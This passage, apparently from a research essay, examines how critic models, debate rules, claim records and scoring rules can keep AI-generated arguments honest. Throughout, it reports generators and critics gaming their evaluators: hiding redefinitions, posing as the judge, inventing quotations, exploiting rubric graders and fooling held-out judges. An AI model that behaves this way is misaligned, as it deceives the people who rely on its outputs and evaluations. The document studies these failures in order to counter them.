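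Something similar happened with computer programs. Over three rounds, the proportion of an unchanged critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent. The generator got past the critic partly by simplifying its programs instead of fixing them.

These results show that adversarial selection can increase the content of a generator's output, but the conditions were favourable. The instructions fixed each biography at eight sentences, so the generator couldn't gain by writing a very short one. The judge could also settle each objection by consulting Wikipedia. This mattered, because the biographies became no more accurate when the verdicts were random. A judge of philosophical arguments is better than random but has nothing like Wikipedia to consult. Counting facts is also a crude measure of content, since "he was a footballer" counts as much as the name of his club and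 the year he joined it.

### Measuring content and soundness separately

The same experiment for philosophy would need to rate each argument's accuracy as well as its content, because content could fall whether the critic had removed bold mistakes or bold truths. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, asked a model for biographies at several required levels of accuracy and measured accuracy and informativeness separately at each level. A study of philosophical arguments could use the same design, with the number of objections survived as the levels.

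A generator would write many arguments about questions such as whether everyone acts from self-interest. Researchers would then draw equal-sized samples from the unselected drafts and from those that had survived one, five, ten and twenty objections. One group of raters would judge whether each argument was sound, and another would judge how much content it had. The groups should not share members, because someone who finds an argument convincing may overestimate its content. Neither group would know how many objections an argument had survived.

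To rate content, the researchers could list disputed cases and rival positions for each question in advance, then count how many of them an argument implies a verdict on. "Everyone always acts from self-interest" implies a verdict on the soldier, the kidney donor and every other case on the list, while "The evidence does not establish that everyone acts from self-interest" implies a verdict on none of them. This avoids the problem of necessary truths, since raters would count open disputes instead of possible worlds. The count would underrate an argument that explains one case deeply, so the researchers might also ask raters which of two arguments they learned more from.

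If content fell while soundness stayed level, selection would be favouring emptier arguments. If content fell and soundness rose, the critic might simply be correcting overconfident drafts, and the raters would have to check some of the rejected arguments to see whether it had thrown out bold but sound ones. If soundness rose and content held steady, the worry would be mistaken, at least for that generator and critic.

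The study would have to be fairly large because ratings of philosophical arguments are noisy. If content ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, researchers would need about 140 arguments at each level of selection to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference between two levels. Five levels would require 700 arguments, which would take one person 175 hours to rate at 15 minutes each. Researchers could start with only the unselected drafts and the survivors of twenty objections, which would take 70 hours and probably be enough to show whether content had fallen by half a point.

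## Holding an arguer to what was first claimed

Raters who compare unselected drafts with arguments that survived twenty objections could find that the survivors are less informative. But they couldn't tell whether a particular survivor still makes its author's original claim unless someone had written that claim down. Philosophers who study dialogue have been designing such records since at least 1970, and some AI researchers now use them.

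### Commitment stores

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin treated an argument as a game in which each player has a commitment store, a running list of what that player has publicly accepted. A store need not match what the player believes. For example, a defendant who knows he is guilty is committed to his innocence once he has declared it in court. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews the systems that followed Hamblin's.

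Speakers add a proposition to their store of commitments when they claim or concede it, and remove it when they retract it. Asking "Why?" doesn't change anyone's commitments, but someone who answers by giving a reason becomes committed to that reason too. The table shows a short dispute between a critic and the fundraiser who says that everyone acts from self-interest.

| Move | Fundraiser's store afterwards | Critic's store afterwards |
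|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser claims that everyone acts from self-interest | Everyone acts from self-interest | Empty |
| Critic asks why | No change | No change |
| Fundraiser answers that people always act on their own desires | Both statements | No change |
| Critic concedes that people always act on their own desires | No change | People always act on their own desires |
| Critic claims that the soldier on the grenade acted for his friends | No change | Both of the critic's statements |
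| Fundraiser retracts his opening claim and loses | People always act on their own desires | No change |

A dispute can be resolved only if somebody gives something up, so the rules have to allow retraction. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, adds that a person who never retracts anything, even when faced with a cogent argument, is hardly a reasonable discussant. But discussion breaks down if people can retract whatever they like. In one of his examples, a speaker agrees that a man is trustworthy, hears an argument that relies on this, and then says that perhaps the man isn't.

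Krabbe's solution, worked out with Douglas Walton in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), is to make the consequences of a retraction depend on what the speaker takes back. A speaker who gives up the opening claim loses the dispute. Speakers may give up a reason, but they also lose any other reasons that supported the claim only in combination with it. Suppose the fundraiser says that donors want rewards because a survey found this and such surveys are reliable. If he stops defending the reliability of surveys, he can't go on citing the survey.

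Concessions are usually easier to withdraw, because the person who made them never agreed to defend them. But someone who has conceded all of an argument's premises and still rejects its conclusion must withdraw at least one premise. A few commitments are harder to withdraw. A speaker who drops something that both sides normally presume has to explain why, and one who rejects a principle that both sides agreed to take for granted has left the discussion.

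These rules would not catch a definitional retreat, because a store lists sentences, not what the speaker means by them. When the fundraiser starts using "self-interest" to mean doing what one most wants, his store still contains "Everyone acts from self-interest", so he has retracted nothing and incurs no penalty.

### Language models as scorekeepers

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a debating platform that uses Prakken's rules. A language model classifies each sentence as a type of move and updates the record of what the speaker is committed to. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own.

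Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine systems built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. The researchers ranked the debaters by their results under the rules, and again by how persuasive readers found them. For the second ranking, 3,234 people compared pairs of excerpts and made 9,702 judgments.

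The readers ranked all nine systems above every student. Under the rules, students took five of the top ten places, including first. The readers ranked that first-place student fifteenth, and their favourite system came thirteenth under the rules.

Robinson and colleagues conclude, very plausibly, that sounding persuasive is different from arguing well, but winning under these rules is a doubtful measure of arguing well. Each AI debater decided for itself whether it had made a losing concession or retraction, so a stubborn one could avoid defeat. The instructions for the more elaborate systems also described conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. The ranking under the rules may therefore partly reflect which debaters refused to give in. The study also did not test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance.

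The scorekeeper could also fail to record that an arguer has weakened a claim, because it discards a new statement if the store already contains one with a similar meaning. If an arguer retreats from "Everyone always acts from self-interest" to "People mostly act from self-interest", a model might treat the second statement as a repetition and leave only the first on record, although the arguer has stopped defending it.

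### Questioning a saved copy

In their debates about physics, Barnes and colleagues found that recording debaters' sentences was not enough to hold them to their claims. They had considered making debaters commit to specific claims in advance, but ambiguous wording let dishonest debaters escape those commitments too.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing a particular passage. The copy has no access to anything that came later, including which part of the argument is now under attack. Each question and answer is limited to 200 characters. A debater can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, who doesn't have to read the rest.

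Suppose the fundraiser has argued that everyone acts from self-interest, so nobody will give without a reward. The critic asks a saved copy whether "self-interest" means seeking one's own benefit or doing what one most wants.

- If the copy chooses own benefit, the critic attacks the first claim with the example of the soldier.
- If it chooses doing what one most wants, the critic attacks the inference, because a donor may most want to feed a stranger's child.
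- If different copies give different answers, the critic shows the judge the contradiction.
- If the copy won't answer, the critic rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the evasion.

The critic has to word the question carefully, since asking about the soldier would reveal which claim is under threat. But the critic could use this by asking one copy about the soldier and another about the donor. A fundraiser who tailors his answers would protect the first claim by saying that the soldier acted from self-interest, and protect the inference by saying that the donor would not. He would then have to explain why doing what one most wants counts as self-interest only in the soldier's case.

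Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they gave no success rate. Their theoretical result is more definite, and it concerns an idealized debate in which a computer program with limited time replaces the human judge. Ordinary debate can then settle the problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that computer scientists believe is larger and that includes problems whose solutions are too long for the judge to read. A critic can question separate copies of the opponent about small details of such a solution, much as if the opponent had written it all down beforehand.

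Human debaters can't be copied, so the team devised a substitute. If an answer surprised the questioner, both debaters returned to the relevant passage, settled what it meant and replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back. Copying is much easier with a language model, because one can save the conversation up to a point and run the model again from there.

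Letting the critic choose which answer to show puts honest arguers at risk. Suppose a model with a consistent view words its answer badly 10 per cent of the time. If the critic asks ten copies, the chance of at least one badly worded answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A judge who sees all ten answers can tell an occasional slip from an even split between two meanings.

Barnes and colleagues also worried about training models under these rules. A debater benefits if its opponent can't predict its answers, but its own copies have to agree with one another. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, in which teammates can't coordinate secretly and lose if they choose different moves. They suspected that such a game has no stable solution, so training might produce strange behaviour.

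### A claim record

A claim record combines a commitment store with a dated statement of what the arguer meant. A system that selects arguments could keep one as follows:

1. Before anyone objects, the arguer states the claim, defines its key terms, lists the conclusions that depend on it and says what would defeat it.
2. The judge logs each objection, the version of the claim it was aimed at, and the verdict.
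3. After each reply, the judge labels the current version kept, narrowed, redefined or withdrawn. Restating both versions without the key word helps to reveal a redefinition.
4. The judge treats any narrowed or redefined version as a new claim and examines it again.

An explanation that leaves every settled case and every conclusion as it was still counts as "kept".

Suppose a critic raises twelve objections against the fundraiser. The first three fail. The fourth, about the soldier, prompts him to redefine "self-interest", and the new version survives five more. In the tenth, the critic points out that the donor does what she most wants and needs no reward, so the fundraiser goes back to the original meaning and claims only that people mostly seek their own benefit. The last two objections fail.

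| Version | Label | Failed objections | Does it support offering every donor a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone always seeks their own benefit | Original | 3 | Yes |
| Everyone does what they most want | Redefined | 5 | No |
| People mostly seek their own benefit | Narrowed from the original | 2 | Only for most donors |

The final version has faced only two of the twelve objections, though without the record a lenient judge might report that the claim had survived all twelve. The three that failed against the original also count in its favor, because anything that refuted "mostly" would have refuted "always" too. The five that failed against the redefined version don't count. The judge also has to check the advice to charities again, since a weaker claim may not support it.

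### What a dated plan can show

Many scientists already keep a similar record through preregistration. They file a time-stamped plan of their hypotheses, methods and analyses, which readers can later compare with the published report. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, argues that the practice helps less than its supporters think.

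On Mayo's account, unreported tests make a procedure less severe, as when researchers try twenty useless treatments and report only the one that "worked". A plan that listed all twenty tests would expose this. Popper's measure compares only how probable the evidence is with and without the hypothesis. It doesn't depend on when someone thought of the hypothesis or how many others they tried, so according to Rubin a plan adds nothing under this measure.

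The same is true of arguments when a reader can assess them directly. If the fundraiser's final version is clear and his advice follows from it, the argument is no worse for having replaced a bad one. Its history matters when a judge treats surviving objections as evidence for it, because the judge then needs to know what survived and how many attempts it took. A claim record is more useful to someone sorting through a thousand drafts than to someone carefully reading one essay.

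Rubin's other argument is more threatening to claim records. Researchers often depart from their plans for good reasons, such as finding that the data don't suit the statistical test they had chosen. Mayo's account depends on how often a procedure would go wrong if repeated many times. Each repetition might call for a different departure, and nobody can list them all, so nobody can calculate the error rate. Rubin concludes that a plan open to such changes is no better than no plan. His conclusion would apply to most preregistered research, since on average about three-quarters of the studies in the five fields he looked at had departed from their plans at least once.

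A claim record allows revisions too. The judge can count the versions the fundraiser tried, but not those he would have tried if the critic had raised other objections. Rubin seems right that this rules out an exact error rate, but the record can still be useful. The psychologist Daniël Lakens, whom Rubin criticizes, thinks readers can consider the alternatives and judge whether a departure made a test more or less severe. Similarly, a judge who sees the meaning of "self-interest" change as soon as the soldier comes up has learned something important, even without an error rate.

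The judge could get closer to a fixed test by freezing the final version, inviting new objections and counting any further change as a failure. But a good argument with a small, repairable mistake would then fail too. Rubin identifies much the same trade-off in statistics, where researchers who cannot change their plan must sometimes use an unsuitable test.

### The price of changing one's mind

Rubin also suggests that filing a plan can make researchers more attached to it, so that they unconsciously resist good criticism. Someone who has declared in advance what would defeat a claim may likewise feel obliged to explain the defeat away. If a generator's reward depends on the label "kept", training will favour replies that disguise a change, whether or not the generator feels anything.

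Suppose the generator earns 1 point for keeping its claim and 0.6 for narrowing it openly. If it disguises the change, it earns 1 point when the judge misses it and nothing when the judge catches it. Disguise then earns more on average than open narrowing if the judge catches fewer than 40 per cent of disguised changes. Raising the reward for open narrowing to 0.9 would lower that threshold to 10 per cent, but the generator could then start with a wildly exaggerated claim and lose only 0.1 points by retreating.

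A generator can also survive objections by claiming very little at the start. "Self-interest plays an important part in human motivation" could still be labeled "kept" after a hundred objections. In cross-examination, a debater who refuses to say whether something is true can't rely on it later, because the opponent can quote the refusal. The same rule helps here. If the fundraiser's first entry lists the advice to reward every donor, a vague claim about an "important part" won't support it, so he has to make a bolder claim or drop the advice. The rule has no effect on a generator that is asked only for a defensible claim and draws no conclusion from it.

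### Positions that models drop or blur

A record would be easier to interpret if models gave up claims only for good reasons. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. They tried to talk the models out of five well-established claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. They said, for instance, that friends should share beliefs, or that the model's convictions were only statistical outputs of its training, but offered no evidence against the claims.

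Every model eventually endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgment. The newer ones were better at resisting appeals to friendship but still yielded to arguments about their own lack of knowledge. Typically, they admitted an abstract point about their training and then let it undermine an ordinary fact. Under Krabbe's rules, they could have withdrawn the admission and kept asserting the fact.

The results don't show how often this would happen in normal use, because Sokol and colleagues ran each 20-turn conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so even once. They also didn't try the same script on people. Still, the study shows why the log should include a verdict on each objection as well as a label on each reply. If a model withdraws a claim after a bad objection, the judge should be able to restore the claim. Contradictory answers from saved copies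 may also reflect instability rather than evasion.

Models can distort a position without any pressure. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had a model write a short argument expressing an assigned position on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A second run of the same model read the argument and tried to identify the position. Across 112 debate topics, none of the nine models tested recovered the assigned position more than 70 per cent of the time.

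GPT-5.4 nearly always recovered the strong positions, but it turned moderate positions into strong ones on the same side about 82 per cent of the time. A model that makes this error while tracking whether a claim has been narrowed might read "people are mostly selfish" as "people are selfish" and label the narrowed claim "kept". When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer would and gave it more time to reason, its overall success rate rose from 59 to 78 per cent.

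Some of the distortion came from how the arguments were written. When GPT-5.4 had to argue that people should abandon AI, human readers judged that all 20 of its arguments opposed the claim. Other errors came from how arguments were read. On 100 arguments about this topic, individual readers matched the majority view of the nine-person group 74 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 matched it 47 per cent of the time. The gap is large, although the comparison covers only one topic and slightly favours the readers, whose votes counted towards the majority.

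Even a fairly good tracker would raise many false alarms if disguised changes were rare. Suppose 50 replies out of 1,000 redefine a term without saying so, and the tracker flags 80 per cent of them but also 10 per cent of the honest replies. It would flag 40 disguised changes and 95 honest replies, so only about 30 per cent of its flags would be correct. Real error rates may be higher, since models in the defensive-writing study disagreed considerably about which claims a rewrite had retracted.

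Penalizing a generator automatically for such flags would be unfair, but a person could use them to choose which replies to check. That person would read 135 replies instead of 1,000, and could compare each one with the dated definition. The ten disguised changes that the tracker missed would still go undetected, and a generator trained on the surviving replies would learn to make more changes like them.

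## Scoring content and changing the critic

A claim record can reveal evasion, but it doesn't stop it from being rewarded. Designers can change which arguments earn a reward, and they can replace or retrain a critic that the generator has learned to get past.

### Making obscurity lose

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose a way to compare language models on questions whose answers people can't fully check. They accept an answer if no critic can prove a specific fault in it within a fixed budget. This is survival again, but their rules make it harder to survive by evasion. They call the method Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, and it works like this:

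1. One model writes a question and its own answer. Every other model may attack either, and a single upheld objection removes the question.
2. A second model answers the question, and loses if it gives up.
3. The first model now acts as critic. It either accepts the answer or raises an objection with a witness, which is evidence that a judge can check by reading a short passage. A counterexample to one step of a proof is a witness.
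4. The two models may debate the objection, and then the remaining models vote on it. If they disagree, people decide.

A critic can object that an answer is wrong, or that it is too obscure to check. A critic who objects to obscurity has to point to the gap, such as an undefined symbol or a major step with no justification. If the judges uphold the objection, the answer loses just as it would for an error. This is harsher than a verdict of "not established", but an author can usually avoid it by filling the gap. If a model shows that the question is ill-posed, for instance because it has two readings with different answers, the question is dropped and neither side gains.

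Marro and colleagues turn the results into rankings with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players from the games they win and lose. If an answerer has strength β and a question has difficulty θ, the chance that the answer survives is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β − θ))

An answerer whose strength equals the difficulty survives half the time, and one whose strength is 2 points higher survives about 88 per cent of the time. The model estimates strength and difficulty from the results, so nobody has to decide in advance how hard a question is.

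### Eight models and 352 questions

In the test, eight models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 each wrote a question in 44 areas of mathematics. The other seven models attempted each of the 352 questions, which made 2,464 pairings. Of these, 1,897 (about 77 per cent) got past the first step, and the answerer won 1,226 of them. The four strongest models produced a usable question in every area, while GPT-3.5 did so in only eight, even with up to five attempts at each.

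The resulting rankings of answerers matched their scores in three mathematics competitions fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. The experiments cost about $3,300 in computing, and people with advanced degrees spent about 90 hours judging disputes.

The rankings hardly changed when a single model, even GPT-3.5, replaced the people as final judge. Marro and colleagues conclude that judging a specific objection is much easier than answering the question. They may be right, but people had settled only 44 of the objections to answers, so replacing them could not have changed the rankings much. Nearly all the objections were also good. When the panel was unanimous, it upheld 566 and rejected 10. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a weak judge can reject a bad objection. Failing to do so was the main fault of the judge in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment.

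Marro and colleagues also looked for wrong answers that had survived, by comparing answers to the same question. A stronger model found that 160 of 3,779 pairs of answers (4.2 per cent) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was at most 0.4 per cent between any two of the four strongest models. However, strong models may make the same mistakes, which this check would miss.

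A similar check would work for philosophy. Researchers could ask a generator to defend the view that everyone always acts out of self-interest and then, using the same definitions, to defend the view that some people act for others. If both arguments survive, the researchers know that the critic has passed at least one unsound argument, even if they can't tell which.

### Faults that nobody can certify

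The method assumes that wrong answers usually contain a fault that someone can prove from a short passage. Marro and colleagues say only some fields fit this assumption well, and leave open whether the method could work for ethical reasoning.

Many philosophical objections have no short proof. Suppose a critic offers the soldier who throws himself on a grenade as a witness against the claim that everyone always acts from self-interest. The witness works only if the judge agrees that the soldier acted for his friends, which is what the two sides dispute. But some philosophical faults can be proved briefly. A critic can quote two passages that use "self-interest" in different senses, or describe a possible case in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion false. A judge could demand a witness for faults like these and weigh other objections in the ordinary way.

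The rules would also need to let critics object that a claim is empty. Mathematical questions ask for a definite result, such as the singular points of a curve, so an empty answer fails. In philosophy, a critic could prove that a claim is empty by showing that the other side already accepts it. For example, someone who believes in altruism can agree that self-interest plays an important part in human motivation, so defending that claim would score nothing.

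The rule about ill-posed questions is riskier in philosophy. A losing generator could cancel the contest by claiming that "Does everyone act from self-interest?" has two readings. Judges could prevent this by settling the question's meaning before the contest and rejecting later complaints about it.

Critics can abuse these charges too. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic learned to complain about the wording of problems, such as whether a number was meant to be real or complex. This rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic also invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. A program could catch invented quotations by searching the text, but someone still has to decide whether a missing step matters.

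### Rewarding claims for their content

A rule that makes empty arguments lose only sets a minimum for content. A reward that rises with content would also give the generator a reason to claim more. The idea has a long history in philosophy. Isaac Levi began to develop a theory of inquiry in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), and *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) describes truth and information as that theory's two basic values.

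Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, argue that people make the same trade-off when they guess. Suppose a student will attend one of four law schools. "Yale or Harvard" is a natural guess and "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is an odd one, even though the odd guess is slightly more likely to be right (70 per cent against 68 per cent in Dorst's *good guesses*, 2022). The natural guess rules out two schools rather than one.

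A simple way to score an argument is to multiply its content by the probability that it is sound. Suppose researchers again measure a claim's content by the share of 20 disputed cases on which it implies a verdict. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Content | Chance that the argument is sound | Content × chance | Average score if unsound arguments lose half their content |
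|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone always acts from self-interest | 1.00 | 10% | 0.10 | −0.35 |
| Everyone does, except towards people they love | 0.60 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Self-interest plays some part in human motivation | 0.05 | 99% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The evidence does not establish that everyone acts from self-interest | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Scoring by soundness alone would rank the comment about the evidence first and the bold claim last. Multiplying soundness by content ranks the claim with an exception for loved ones first. But it also ranks the bold claim above the nearly empty one, which would reward a generator for making claims that are probably false.

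The last column corrects this by subtracting half of an argument's content if the argument is unsound. If p is the chance that an argument is sound, its average score is content × (p − (1 − p)/2), which is positive only when p is above one third. If the penalty were all of the content instead of half, p would have to be above one half, and the nearly empty claim would come first. The ranking therefore depends on how much the designers care about boldness. Linnemann and Azhar make the same point in *Better permissible guesses* (2024) about Dorst and Mandelkern's account, in which the weighting decides which guesses are permissible.

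### Padding an argument with true details

Any reward for content encourages padding. Scoring arguments against a fixed list of disputed cases would avoid rewarding irrelevant facts, but a generator with access to the list could add a one-line verdict on every case. The judge would have to count only the verdicts that the argument supports.

Chen and colleagues rewarded accuracy, detail and relevance together. When they multiplied the weight on detail by ten, the number of correct claims per answer rose by about a third, to 44.2, and accuracy barely changed. But the share of answers that the outside judge preferred to the original model's fell below half, to 45.7 per cent.

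Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained models with this method and four others. Under this reward, biographies with more claims that were true but off-topic scored higher, because the accuracy term outweighed the relevance term. About 36 per cent of the biographies contained such claims, but that was the lowest share among the methods that produced long answers. The reward therefore probably didn't cause the padding, although it does allow it.

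None of the five methods clearly outperformed the untrained model on the tests they shared. Amatya and colleagues gave Chen's method only a tenth of the original training steps, so this result doesn't refute the published gains, but nobody has yet reproduced those gains independently.

Filtering for relevance can also remove relevant claims. A language model removed claims it classified as off-topic, and two of the researchers checked a sample. The model was correct for 99 per cent of the claims it kept, but for only 55 per cent of those it removed. In philosophy, a filter like this might remove an unexpected comparison that is the best part of an argument.

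### Claims with probabilities attached

A generator can also say how likely its claims are to be true. A scoring rule then sets a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if people minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is a proper rule. Its penalty is (q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the real chance is p, the average penalty is

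p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q equals p. A penalty equal to the plain distance between q and a would not be proper, because someone who thought a claim 70 per cent likely would do best to say 100 per cent.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that proper rules also reward informative probabilities. Suppose half the claims on a list are true. Someone who says 50 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated and gets an average Brier penalty of 0.25. Someone who says either 90 or 10 per cent, and whose claims in each group turn out true 90 and 10 per cent of the time respectively, is equally well calibrated but gets a penalty of 0.09.

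The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is −ln of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. If a claim stated at 99.99 per cent turns out to be false, the logarithmic penalty is 9.2, while a Brier penalty can never exceed 1.

This difference matters when a reward combines confidence with correctness. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training models to state their confidence along with an answer. In the version set out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so it should give the answer most likely to be right. With the logarithmic penalty, an honest model with a 50 per cent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would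 do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

None of these rules stops a generator from choosing easy claims. It could assign a probability of 99.9 per cent to the claim that self-interest plays some part in human motivation and receive almost no penalty. The judge should therefore choose the claims, for example by asking for a probability on each of the 20 disputed cases.

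The judge also needs to know what turned out to be true. The judge can check a premise about how often people donate anonymously, but nobody can look up whether the soldier was selfish. Scoring the generator against a panel's verdict on the soldier would train it to predict the panel's verdicts.

### Critics kept out of training

Developers can test whether a generator has merely learned to satisfy its critic by scoring the same arguments with critics that weren't used in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model graded answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies regraded them using the same criteria. The panel gave credit only when all three agreed. If the training grader's scores rise and the panel's don't, the model being trained has probably learned to exploit the training grader.

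*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, reports a case in medicine. During training against a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39 to 65 per cent. Training against a strong judge showed no such trend. But judges who compared whole answers without the list of criteria still preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The criteria had left out something important, although the strong judge had applied them well.

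A critic kept out of training can have the same blind spots as the critic used in training. The review also describes models trained against judges that reasoned before giving a verdict. The models learned to fool both these judges and the separate judge meant to catch them, winning 89.6 per cent of the separate judge's comparisons on a creative writing test.

Tuning a judge on a small sample creates a similar problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched human labels 80 per cent of the time on 15 software projects. It matched them 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54 projects.

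A held-out critic also becomes a less reliable test once developers use it to choose between generators. If they train twenty generators and release the one that does best against the held-out critic, they have selected for arguments that get past that critic. They would then need a new critic to find out how good the released generator is.

### Retraining the critic

Developers can instead keep training the critic on the generator's latest arguments. This worked better than leaving the critic unchanged in *RLAC*'s biographies and Kenton and colleagues' mathematics problems. Without a critic, Kenton and colleagues' model learned to write remarks in which it posed as the judge or the critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such remarks 30 per cent of the way through training. They didn't appear when a critic was trained alongside the model. In preliminary trials, using a fixed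 critic worked no better than using none.

The critic is likely to need a lot of computing power. In *TraceForge* (2026), a critic learned to tell a model's real reasoning from imitations. A critic smaller than the generator soon relied on superficial clues and gave the generator nothing useful to learn from, so the developers used one at least as large. Kenton and colleagues also had to quarter the learning rate to keep training stable, and used about half of each batch for the critic. However, a critic can reduce the number of checks needed. *RLAC*'s critic picked out one doubtful fact at a time, so training its larger model on eight-sentence biographies took about 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for a method that checked every fact.

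A retrained critic learns to do whatever earns it a reward. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic persuaded the judge with spurious objections. Philosophy has no reference source like Wikipedia to check answers against, so a critic and a generator could both become better at persuading the judge without the arguments improving.

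*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a reward better suited to writing that has no answer key. The critic is rewarded for valid, specific criticism that the writer adopts, and training alternates between the critic and the writer. This reduces the incentive to object to everything, but another language model judges validity, so the reward still has that model's blind spots.

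Using several critics with different weaknesses makes the scoring depend less on any one of them. One could look for counterexamples, another for words that change meaning, and a third for conclusions that don't follow. Models from different companies may also differ more in what they miss than copies of one model do.

Each added critic will also reject some sound arguments. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 drafts were sound, and one critic left 270 sound drafts and 140 unsound ones. Two critics with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave 243 sound drafts and 28 unsound ones. Five would leave 177 sound drafts and, on average, fewer than one unsound draft. The fifth critic would reject about 20 sound drafts and only one unsound one. Real critics share some blind spots, so additional critics would remove fewer unsound drafts than this.

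People can also serve as held-out critics. Reading a random sample of 100 surviving arguments, at 15 minutes each, would take 25 hours. Developers should not train the generator on those verdicts if they want to use the same readers again.
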